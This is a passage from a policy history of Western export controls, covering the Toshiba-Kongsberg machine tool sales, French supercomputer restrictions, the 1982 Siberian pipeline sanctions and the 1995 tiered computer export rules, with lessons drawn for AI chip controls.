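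The parties signed five contracts in 1981. C. Itoh, Toshiba Machine's usual export broker, agreed to deliver four machines and to provide spare parts and service for five years. Toshiba Machine admitted that it had used C. Itoh to avoid making Japanese licensing officials suspicious. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, sold Tekmashimport the NC-2000 numerical controllers, the computers that guided the machines. It also agreed with Toshiba Machine to supply the controllers for installation before shipment. The last two contracts were for paying Wako Koeki, which had arranged the deal.

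Both companies lied to get the export licences they needed. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting the TDP 70/110, a two-axis model, to an electric power utility in Leningrad. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Kongsberg told Norwegian officials its controller was for less advanced machinery and labelled the goods "spare parts". MITI's inspectors did not question Toshiba Machine's application, and no Japanese official noticed that the company had shipped different machines, although each was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes.

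The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where two were in place by December 1983. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to install the equipment, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis propeller machines, this time disguised as drilling machines, and they were working in Leningrad by late 1984. Together, the two sets cost $28.1 million.

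Western intelligence apparently missed the sales until 1985. That December, according to Japanese officials, Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, threatened to reveal them unless someone paid him, and then wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had worked out the story from clues. King's College London notes that both accounts may be true. A Detroit newspaper made the affair public in late April 1987.

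### Penalties in three countries

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year and C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months. The ban cost Toshiba Machine an estimated $100 million or more, about 12% of its exports. Police arrested two of the company's employees. Its president and three other executives resigned, followed by the chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba. The government then raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and promised to enlarge its licensing staff. Nearly three years later, according to a National Academies paper on Japan, Tokyo appeared committed to much stricter enforcement than before.

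Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and charged the manager with giving false information to licensing officials. The law allowed only two years to bring charges for export violations, and the police let the deadline pass. Some employees who may have been involved never went to court. The government proposed extending the limit to ten years and reviewed every Kongsberg export licence since 1970.

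Many members of the US Congress wanted to punish the companies too, and several smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. But the machines had involved no American goods or technology, and a speaker at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that only Japanese law reached a company like Toshiba. Congress could still close the American market. Senator Jake Garn proposed banning imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including their parent companies, for two to five years. The Senate rejected a permanent ban by 78 votes to 19.

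The Reagan administration opposed Garn's amendment because it might provoke retaliation and make allies less willing to work through CoCom. IBM, General Electric, Motorola and other large American companies also lobbied against it. Apple said Toshiba was the only supplier of the printer for its desktop publishing system. Congress included a version of the amendment in the 1988 trade act but limited the import ban to the two offending subsidiaries.

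Trade gave the United States and Toshiba leverage over each other, as Hirschman's theory would predict. Toshiba made about a tenth of its sales in the United States, but American manufacturers had built its parts into their own products, so a ban would have hurt them as well. A letter in the files of the CIA (1987) describes the smaller measures the administration took instead, such as declining to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence and auditing the parent company's internal controls.

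### How much the machines helped Soviet submarines

A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. By this estimate, the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO specialists could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but only from 10 miles away afterwards.

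Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and there are good reasons to doubt the largest claims. The first two machines reached the shipyard in 1983, so they could not have made the propellers of submarines already at sea by then. The Soviet Union was also making progress by itself, and its newest attack submarines were reportedly 100 times quieter than older ones. A submarine's engines and pumps make noise as well as its propellers. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, then decided that the five-axis machines did and that the larger nine-axis ones were for aircraft carriers.

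The Soviet Union may already have had similar equipment. The investigations revealed that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*).

King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage to the US Navy, which is too wide to show how much harm the leak did. The US and Japanese governments also had a stake in the size of the estimate, because Congress was discussing whether Japan should pay compensation. The Soviet Union clearly thought the machines were worth having, and they probably improved its propellers, but it is uncertain how much they contributed to the overall quietening of its submarines.

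A machine tool can keep producing for decades, so even a very small leak may do lasting harm. Toshiba's sale of eight machines was enough to worry the US Navy, whereas eight smuggled AI chips would be almost useless. The closest modern equivalent would be the diversion of chipmaking equipment.

### The breach came from inside

In January 1987 the National Academies' panel called the surveillance of exports to non-member countries "the weakest link in the multilateral system". Toshiba Machine, however, shipped the machines directly to the Soviet Union from Japan, a CoCom member, with a licence from the Japanese government.

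Before the scandal, Japan had about 10 officials overseeing 200,000 export licences a year, or about 80 per official per working day. It added 20 more only after the scandal broke. Norway had six officials. The United States employed 620 people in licensing, inspection and enforcement, but they could do little about a false declaration in Tokyo. A Soviet buyer could look for a willing company in whichever member state checked least, so weak controls in one country undermined strict controls in the others.

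Japan and Norway were not unusually lax in enforcing export controls. News of Kongsberg's earlier business led other governments to investigate their own companies, and they discovered more offences. Bown concludes that few NATO members were enforcing their laws adequately.

Japan and Norway are both in Country Group A:5 today. This status reflects the reliability of their governments, but a few companies that stood to make money committed the 1981 fraud. A chip exporter or data-centre operator in a trusted country could make a similar false declaration, and a crate of chips is far easier to hide than a 220-tonne machine.

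Washington can reach foreign chip sellers more easily than it could reach Toshiba. The foreign direct product rule already existed in the 1980s, but it applied to foreign goods made with American technology, and Toshiba's machines involved none. Nearly every advanced chip depends on such technology, so Washington can punish the seller directly. But it still needs evidence, which often depends on the partner country's customs officers or on a whistleblower like Kumagai.

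### What the controls cost American companies

The study that misjudged the weakest link became better known for its estimate of what American controls cost. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, put the direct cost at $9.3 billion in 1985:

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
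| Administration | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Licences denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

Finan also estimated that the lost exports had eliminated 188,000 jobs and that the American economy had lost $17.1 billion in total. Four-fifths of the lost exports would have gone to other Western countries, so the controls, though meant to hurt the Soviet Union, mainly reduced trade with friendly countries. Companies in those countries avoided American components partly because they would have needed Washington's permission to re-export products that contained them.

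The largest figure in the table rests on evidence from one industry. The United States had loosened and then tightened its reading of the common rules on analytic instruments, and Finan used these changes to measure the loss in sales, which came to between 7% and 12%. For exports that needed individual licences, Finan applied a rate of 10% to those going to CoCom countries and a higher rate to those going to some other Western destinations. Finan halved the rate for exports under bulk licences, which cover many shipments, and used a tenth of it for goods that needed no specific licence. These two reductions were subjective. Finan called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate that was probably too low because it left out long-term effects.

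The total counts some losses twice, because companies would have funded the missing research and earned the missing profits largely from sales that Finan had already counted as lost. It also includes the value of licences that the government denied, although denying some sales is the purpose of export controls.

Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, makes a more basic objection to measuring the cost by lost sales. If a company cannot export a machine, its workers and factories normally end up making something else, usually less profitably. Elwell suggests that the loss to the whole economy is between 5% and 35% of the lost exports. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion, this gives $0.4–2.6 billion a year. The companies that lost customers still bear their own losses, and a lasting loss of market share could slow their research.

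Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw export controls, denounced the report and its authors, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20–50 billion a year. This is far more than $9.3 billion, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the Pentagon was estimating the damage from technology that got through despite the controls. To justify the controls' cost, it would have needed to show how much damage they prevented.

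The panel wanted to ease the burden on trade within the West. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel recommended ending the Pentagon's effective veto over technology sales and aligning American controls with those of the allies. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the study energised reformers, but the Toshiba disclosure then took away much of their momentum. Perle complained that year that "six years of hard work are threatened by commercial greed".

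### Why the allies cooperated

American aid explains some of the cooperation in CoCom's first years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in economic and military aid. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that allowed exports of strategic goods to the communist bloc. The United States was also the only source of many advanced products. Aid fell sharply after 1955, European industry recovered, and trade with the East grew, but CoCom lasted almost four more decades without that leverage.

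In *Economic Containment* (1992), Mastanduno gives more weight to how Washington led the group. He argues that allies cooperated best when American officials concentrated on goods with clear military value and set an example by controlling their own exporters. Cooperation suffered when the United States pushed for a wider economic campaign against the Soviet Union, or sought exceptions for its own companies while asking allies to restrict theirs.

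Mastanduno writes in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990) that the United States and Western Europe differed over how much they gained from trade with the East, how useful it was to restrict that trade, and how it related to security. Trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports, compared with 2–6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. An embargo that cost American companies little could therefore be expensive for German ones.

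This account fits the 1980s fairly well. The allies accepted that the Soviet Union was a military threat and agreed to add machine tools, robotics and semiconductor equipment to the control lists. They resisted when Washington used CoCom to punish Soviet conduct. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed an embargo on large turnkey projects, which are complete plants delivered ready to run. After Poland imposed martial law, Washington tried to add oil and gas equipment, and the wider quarrel over a Siberian gas pipeline came to a head in 1982. The Europeans had a commercial version of the fear of entrapment: they did not want to be drawn into an economic conflict with Moscow that served American aims more than their own.

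Good leadership could produce agreement within CoCom, but it took a scandal and the threat of losing American customers to get Japan to put inspectors in place. Japan and Norway then tightened their controls within months, which fits Drezner's finding that allies give way to economic pressure more easily than adversaries do. A patron that fears alienating its allies will often wait for a scandal before applying such pressure, as the United States did when it ignored the French presses.

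The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the common threat that had persuaded the allies to accept CoCom's costs. CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994 (Federal Register 1994). Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members much more freedom to choose what to control, so the United States had to decide largely by itself which countries could buy powerful computers.

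## French computers and the Siberian pipeline: supply as leverage on allies

CoCom's members kept Western technology from communist countries, but the United States sometimes withheld technology from its own allies. In the 1960s it refused to let France buy large computers for designing nuclear weapons, but France still built a hydrogen bomb. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline, which the Soviet Union went on to build.

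### The ban on computers for French weapons

France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and planned a force of bombers and missiles under its own command. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, senior American officials worried that a French bomb could start an arms race in Western Europe or even "trigger" a nuclear war. The second worry was about entrapment, since the United States would probably have had to join the war.

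The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) set out President Johnson's policy. Departments that controlled exports were to block any help that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads and missiles, and anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. The order covered private companies and sales through third countries but left room for cooperation on other programmes.

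Weapons designers wanted large computers to simulate an explosion many times before testing a device. In 1964 the American company Control Data released the CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and IBM announced a competitor. These machines interested France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, which ran the country's civil nuclear research and, through a division called the DAM, its weapons work.

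Late that year the White House had to decide on two computer sales and a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk urged quick approval of the uranium. The United States had promised in a 1959 agreement to supply it, and France would have taken a refusal as a breach of faith. No agreement covered the computers, so Rusk saw less political risk in blocking them and asked for more time.

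According to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), Washington refused the computer licence in May 1965. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed a compromise that let the civil side of the CEA buy American machines but kept the ban on its weapons division, the DAM. The civil side received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Since both sides belonged to one agency, the compromise could work only if the CEA kept its weapons designers off its civil computers.

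### How much the ban delayed the hydrogen bomb

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. The same progression took the United States a little over seven years, Britain and the Soviet Union between four and five, and China less than three. China did it without American computers, so the lack of a CDC 6600 can't be the main reason France was slow.

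Pierre Billaud, a physicist who directed the DAM's design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the French government. The Defence Ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research because it wanted simpler warheads for its aircraft and missiles first. President de Gaulle accepted this until he realised that China might get ahead of France. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.

Billaud counts computers among France's advantages, not its obstacles, because the Limeil team had powerful American machines that the first American designers had lacked, including an IBM Stretch, the fastest computer of the early 1960s. The ban kept the best machines from one customer, but France could still spread its calculations over several smaller American computers. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

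There are signs that the shortage hurt a little. In June 1965, a month after the refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all the centre's computing time to write a new simulation program. Billaud thought the team needed an idea rather than a better program, and removed him. But the idea came partly from computer runs. In early 1967 an engineer noticed a strange effect in some results, and his colleagues' explanation of it led to the design that worked. With faster machines, they might have noticed the effect sooner.

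Billaud has a personal stake in this history, since his superiors removed him from Limeil in 1966 for lack of progress. Still, less than two years passed between the refusal and the successful design, and for much of that time the ministry was not paying for the research. The ban probably delayed France by months rather than years.

### Plan Calcul

In 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. It merged two French firms into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) and supported the new company with public money and orders. Histories often trace the programme to two shocks: the American company General Electric took control of Bull, France's largest computer maker, in 1964, and the licence refusal followed a year later.

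Maurice Allègre, one of the officials who started the programme, rejected the military explanation. In a 2008 interview, Netaffair's *Maurice Allègre*, he said that its purpose was economic, although the American attitude had upset "the military people". CII's products support his account, since they were mainly medium-sized machines for business and administration, and plans for a very large computer, the P4, stayed vague. A government that mainly wanted to replace the CDC 6600 would have begun with the P4.

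Allègre's account probably goes too far, however. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, places the programme within de Gaulle's foreign policy, and the archives contain a 1968 paper on extra money for a "military Plan Calcul". The refusal showed French ministers that Washington could use computers as a political weapon, which made it easier to justify spending public money on a domestic supplier. Even without the refusal, the sale of Bull would probably have led to some kind of programme.

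Plan Calcul did not free France from American technology. According to Patstec, a French programme that preserves scientific instruments, CII's 10070 computer was of American origin. The government had hoped to set up an ordinary industry but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. Time reported that the government gave up after nearly nine years and approved CII's merger with the French subsidiary of the American company Honeywell. The refusal helped to create a rival to American computer makers, but a weak one that French taxpayers had to support.

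Resentment spread beyond France. At a meeting of science ministers in January 1966, a Belgian delegate complained that the United States was keeping new technology from Europeans. That June Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, suggested a NATO computer centre with American and European machines, which governments and companies could use over telephone lines. In his memorandum, in the U.S. State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, he presented the centre as one way to remove the impression that Washington wanted to keep Europe behind. Under Secretary of State George Ball was wary of such schemes and wrote that the United States should not give away its technological superiority "for nothing". Officials were still discussing the centre in late 1968.

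### Why Washington relaxed the ban

President Nixon, who took office in 1969, thought an independent French nuclear force was in the American interest. In 1973 he secretly offered President Pompidou help with it and asked for no political concessions in return, according to the U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. But the 1964 directive and the Debré–Fowler compromise remained in force.

In 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told the French that he would look favourably on a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, for weapons design, and they ordered one. But the same year the US government advised IBM to drop its talks with the French weapons laboratory. IBM, which had lost a customer by obeying the ban, protested when it learned that Control Data was about to make the sale.

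In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed letting the French buy one advanced computer from whichever American company they chose. In 1975, some officials wanted France in return either to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, or to accept stricter rules on civil nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France would never sign a treaty for one computer, and doubted that the sale would change its export policy much.

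The next year, Kissinger recommended the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal would offend France and might slow its programme "somewhat", but could not stop it. He suggested announcing the approval only after a satisfactory visit by President Giscard d'Estaing, to encourage French cooperation on nuclear exports and other matters. He hoped for goodwill but did not propose a trade. By then France had deployed its own nuclear missiles, so the United States could no longer influence whether it had a nuclear force.

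Hirschman's theory compares only what each side would lose if trade ended. By that measure Washington had the advantage, because France depended far more on American computers than the United States did on French orders. But de Gaulle regarded an independent nuclear force as essential to French sovereignty and would not give it up for computers. In 1966, between the refusal and the compromise, he took France out of NATO's integrated military command. The American directive, written to avoid helping France build nuclear weapons, also did not specify what France would receive if it stopped.

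### Sanctions on the Siberian pipeline

Around 1980, West European companies and banks agreed to help the Soviet Union build a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to the Czechoslovak border. They would supply pipe, equipment and loans, and the Soviet Union would repay them with gas. The Reagan administration disliked the plan because it expected the gas to make Western Europe dependent on Moscow and to earn the Soviet Union hard currency that it could spend on weapons.

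On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law to crush the independent trade union Solidarity. Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he announced sanctions that included a halt to American exports of equipment for transporting oil and gas. The pipeline was vulnerable to this halt because its compressor stations needed about 120 large gas turbines, which companies in West Germany, Italy and Britain were to build around rotors from General Electric. General Electric had shipped only a little over twenty sets of rotors before the sanctions stopped it.

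The only other company that could make the rotors, France's Alsthom-Atlantique, had a General Electric licence, and the December sanctions did not cover it. Washington tried to persuade its allies to limit their loans to the Soviet Union but failed to get a firm commitment at the Versailles summit in early June. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies producing under American licences, even if they had signed their contracts before the sanctions began. Like today's foreign direct product rule, the extension covered goods made abroad with American technology.

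The Europeans objected to the method and to the unequal sacrifice. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and six weeks after extending the pipeline sanctions he renewed the American grain agreement for another year. American farmers could therefore keep selling to Moscow, while the sanctions barred John Brown, which built turbines near Glasgow, from filling a pipeline order worth about £100 million at a time of very high unemployment. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest European ally, told Parliament that it was wrong for a powerful country to prevent the fulfilment of existing contracts.

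### European governments order their companies to deliver

Companies caught between two governments normally obey the one that can hurt them more, so the European governments made it illegal, or at least embarrassing, to obey Washington. On 2 August Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid John Brown and three other companies to comply with the American order. On 23 August France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to make it deliver its compressors. Italy told its companies to honour their contracts, and West Germany, which had no such law, encouraged its companies to do the same. The European Community protested that the American rules violated international law.

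A Dutch court reached the same conclusion in September. Sensor, an American-owned company in the Netherlands, had refused to deliver seismic equipment for the Soviet Union because of the sanctions. Its French customer sued, and the court ordered Sensor to deliver, holding that the United States had no jurisdiction over a Dutch company's sale.

The first compressors left Le Havre on a Soviet ship on 26 August. The same day the US Commerce Department barred Dresser France and the French company Creusot-Loire from receiving American goods and technology. It later extended the ban to the turbine makers in Italy, Britain and West Germany. Dresser cut its French subsidiary off from the company's computer in Pittsburgh, which the engineers in France needed for technical data.

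The penalties were severe for Dresser France, but the dispute was now between governments. To make the allies give way, Washington would have had to do much wider damage to their economies and to American companies doing business there. Instead, it soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, had opposed the June extension and announced his resignation a week after it. His successor, George Shultz, looked for a way to end the dispute.

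On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions in a radio address. He said the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom's controls and to coordinate their lending policies. France immediately denied being party to any such agreement. In May 1983 members of the International Energy Agency agreed to avoid undue dependence on any single gas supplier. The allies had moved somewhat towards the American position, but through negotiation after the sanctions ended.

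The CIA had concluded in August 1982 that the Soviet Union would meet its gas commitments through the 1980s in any case, partly by using spare capacity in older pipelines. Even full European compliance would probably only have delayed the project. Soviet gas began arriving under the new contracts in 1984.

### When allies gave way

American pressure over a Soviet pipeline had worked better twenty years earlier. Bruce Jentleson's *Pipeline Politics* (1986), a history of the dispute over energy trade with the Soviet Union, covers both episodes. In November 1962, at American urging, NATO called on its members to stop selling wide steel pipe to the Soviet Union, which was building an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government blocked West German steelmakers from delivering the 163,000 tons they had contracted to sell, and members of his party walked out of parliament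 so that it lacked the quorum to overturn the decision. Britain refused to join the embargo.

Adenauer gave up a large order at a time when West Germany's security depended directly on American troops and the Soviet Union had threatened West Berlin only months before. In 1982 West Germany still needed those troops, but it had built up a decade of valuable trade with the East, and almost nobody in Bonn believed Reagan would withdraw protection over turbines. By Hirschman's measure, the pipeline contracts had become harder to give up. The American threat was also limited to a few companies, and their governments could choose to bear the losses.

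Drezner's finding that allies concede more readily than adversaries fits West Germany in 1963 and Japan after the Toshiba scandal, but not France in 1965 or Western Europe in 1982. His explanation, that allies concede because they expect few future disputes, accounts for the exceptions better. De Gaulle expected many disputes with Washington, and in 1982 the Europeans feared that if they accepted American control over contracts already signed, they would have to accept it again in the next quarrel. Japan faced a much easier demand, because it was asked to enforce a rule against arming the Soviet Union that it had already accepted.

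The suppliers' rivals gained from both pipeline embargoes. The Soviet Union made more of its own wide pipe after 1962 and finished the oil pipeline, though late. In 1982 the American company Caterpillar lost sales of pipelaying tractors to Komatsu of Japan, which had machines ready to sell. French computer makers had nothing comparable to a CDC 6600 and still needed subsidies when Plan Calcul ended. The threat of a cut-off can make a partner pay for an alternative, but the alternative's success depends on how hard the product is to make.

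Caterpillar and other exporters complained that foreign customers now saw American suppliers as unreliable. In 1985 Congress amended the Export Administration Act so that a president could not normally use foreign policy controls to block deliveries under existing contracts. The change reassured customers but gave up some of the leverage Reagan had tried to use.

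## The four-tier computer export rules of 1995

The closest precedent for tiered access to AI chips dates from 6 October 1995, a year and a half after CoCom dissolved. The Clinton administration sorted every country into one of four tiers and set a different limit for each on the speed of American computers it could buy without a licence. By 2002 the government had merged two of the tiers and raised the limit for China and Russia from 7,000 to 190,000 units on the official measure of computer speed.

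### Four tiers and their thresholds

That measure was MTOPS, short for millions of theoretical operations per second. A personal computer of 1998 with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set out the details (the bureau took the name BIS in 2002):

| Tier | Countries | When a sale needed a licence |
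|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | 106, including most of Latin America, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
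| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost always |

In tier 3, "military" buyers included anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, such as weapons programmes, the quality of export controls and past licensing. Relations with the United States were only one criterion, so Israel was in the same tier as China, and South Korea was in tier 2 despite being a treaty ally.

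According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, while many important military uses needed 10,000 or more. The forecast came largely from a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the study in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) and found no data behind the claim that slower machines were already "uncontrollable". The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the departments had asked for this. Officials could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000.

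GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether the controls could still work. GAO said that American companies dominated foreign sales, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that China, India and Russia made only a few weaker machines. Commerce replied that counting foreign suppliers was a Cold War habit that made little sense in a global market. GAO had the better evidence about finished computers in 1998, but that evidence was soon outdated because buyers were learning to build fast machines by combining slower ones.

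### Three sales to weapons laboratories and a military institute

The 1996 rules made sellers responsible for deciding whether a buyer was military. Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of fast computers rose roughly elevenfold. American companies exported 3,967 machines between January 1996 and September 1997, with 72% going to tier 1 and under 6% to tier 3. China bought 77, none under an individual licence.

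In September 1996 the Californian company Silicon Graphics shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main laboratories for designing nuclear warheads. With extra processors, each could reach 4,400 million operations per second, which was between the two tier 3 limits, a range in which civilian buyers did not need a licence. The laboratory said it would model water pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. Silicon Graphics (1997) admitted that it had not asked the right questions before the sale.

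Silicon Graphics could easily have found out what its Russian customer did. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that a 1995 Commerce Department guide had listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". At almost the same time, the White House turned down requests from IBM and Hewlett-Packard for licences to sell similar machines to the same laboratory. Silicon Graphics made the sale without asking permission. It later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

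IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew that its customer, Arzamas-16, was Russia's other warhead laboratory. In February 1996 IBM applied to sell the laboratory one powerful RS/6000 computer and ship it from Germany, but the German government refused in May. USIS's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reports that the subsidiary then sold a Russian intermediary 16 separate RS/6000 computers and two high-speed switches to link them. It also arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility. The 16 computers left the Netherlands by truck in early October, about when Washington also rejected the sale of the single computer. Another computer followed in February 1997.

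*IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that the subsidiary told its headquarters the computers were for oilfield research. The subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid about $8.7 million, four times its revenue from the sales. Export law required a licence to knowingly supply a nuclear weapons programme with a computer of any speed, so splitting one computer into 16 did not make the sale legal.

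Physics Today's *Washington Briefings* suggests that the United States might never have learned of either sale if a Russian official had not boasted to reporters in January 1997. Russia at first refused to return the IBM machines. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that Russia agreed in 1999 to move them to a civilian computing centre.

Russian officials also said that American negotiators had hinted at access to such computers if Russia signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, since its laboratories would then have to simulate explosions. The Americans denied it. If the hints were real, Washington was bargaining with access that its own rules did not allow.

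The sale to China went through Hong Kong, which was in tier 2. In February 1997 Sun Microsystems exported a server of about 2,700 MTOPS that ended up at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military institute that taught missile and rocket technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* reports that Sun sold the server to a Hong Kong firm, a sale that needed no licence, and understood that it was going to a scientific institute near Beijing. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) brought charges against a Sun subsidiary, alleging that a statement to investigators gave the server's use as "city electricity". A civilian institute could have bought the same server legally, so the case depended on who the buyer was.

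Sun, two subsidiaries and the Hong Kong firm settled for a total of $313,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). The settlement, a small sum for a large computer company, came almost seven years after the sale and also covered two servers for the Egyptian army.

Tier 1 countries also served as transit points. Besides the IBM machines, other computers went from Germany to Arzamas-16 in 1996, and a Texan company paid $40,000 in fines over them, according to *Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002). Foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers that had left the United States without a licence. GAO could not establish whether tier 1 countries had let other machines through.

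### Congress orders notices and inspections

In November 1997 Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 to reverse part of the liberalisation. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to inspect every such computer after delivery.

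GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) covers the 938 notices that exporters sent in the first 13 months. Agencies objected to 101 of them, including 59 for sales to China. Only 16 of the 101 then received a licence. Commerce denied six and blocked the other 79 by returning them without a decision, often because the exporter had not supplied enough information. Some sellers avoided the process by switching to computers below 2,000 MTOPS.

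Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received fast computers without a licence. GAO took this as proof that the notices caught suspect buyers whom sellers had missed. Commerce answered that nine was under 3% of the earlier unlicensed sales. Neither figure shows how many military buyers went undetected, because the agencies could object only to buyers they recognised as military.

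The inspections fell far short of what Congress had ordered:

| Destination | Computers exported, Nov. 1997 – Nov. 1998 | Inspected |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 |
| Other | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China did not allow such inspections until June 1998, and then only for computers sold with a Chinese end-user certificate, which American rules did not require until 1999. Britain, France and Germany also kept American inspectors out, but they checked the machines themselves and reported the results.

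All 104 completed inspections were favourable. An unfinished inspection found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military buyer. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building and note its serial number, but could rarely tell what it was calculating. Officials at the nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to hide, and that finding out would take experts and an intrusive search of its data.

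The 1996 rules provided for closer supervision of sales that needed a licence. BXA could require guards, daily usage logs and a ban on access by tier 4 nationals, and generally forbade remote terminals outside the building without permission. But 96% of fast computers were exported without a licence, and officials told GAO that for the licensed ones they no longer read the logs, made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded supervision as the exporter's job.

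### How the thresholds aged

Processors improved so quickly that the limits soon covered ordinary office machines. In July 1999 the White House expected computers that had counted as "high performance" in 1995 to go on sale in the tens of thousands within months. The limits for tier 3 rose five times:

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
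| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The separate limit for military buyers ended in August 2000, although the ban on knowingly supplying weapons programmes remained. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Brazil moved up to tier 1, and in January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) abolished tier 2 and moved its remaining members to tier 1. Buyers in Hong Kong, through which Sun's server had reached Changsha, could then buy any American computer without a licence.

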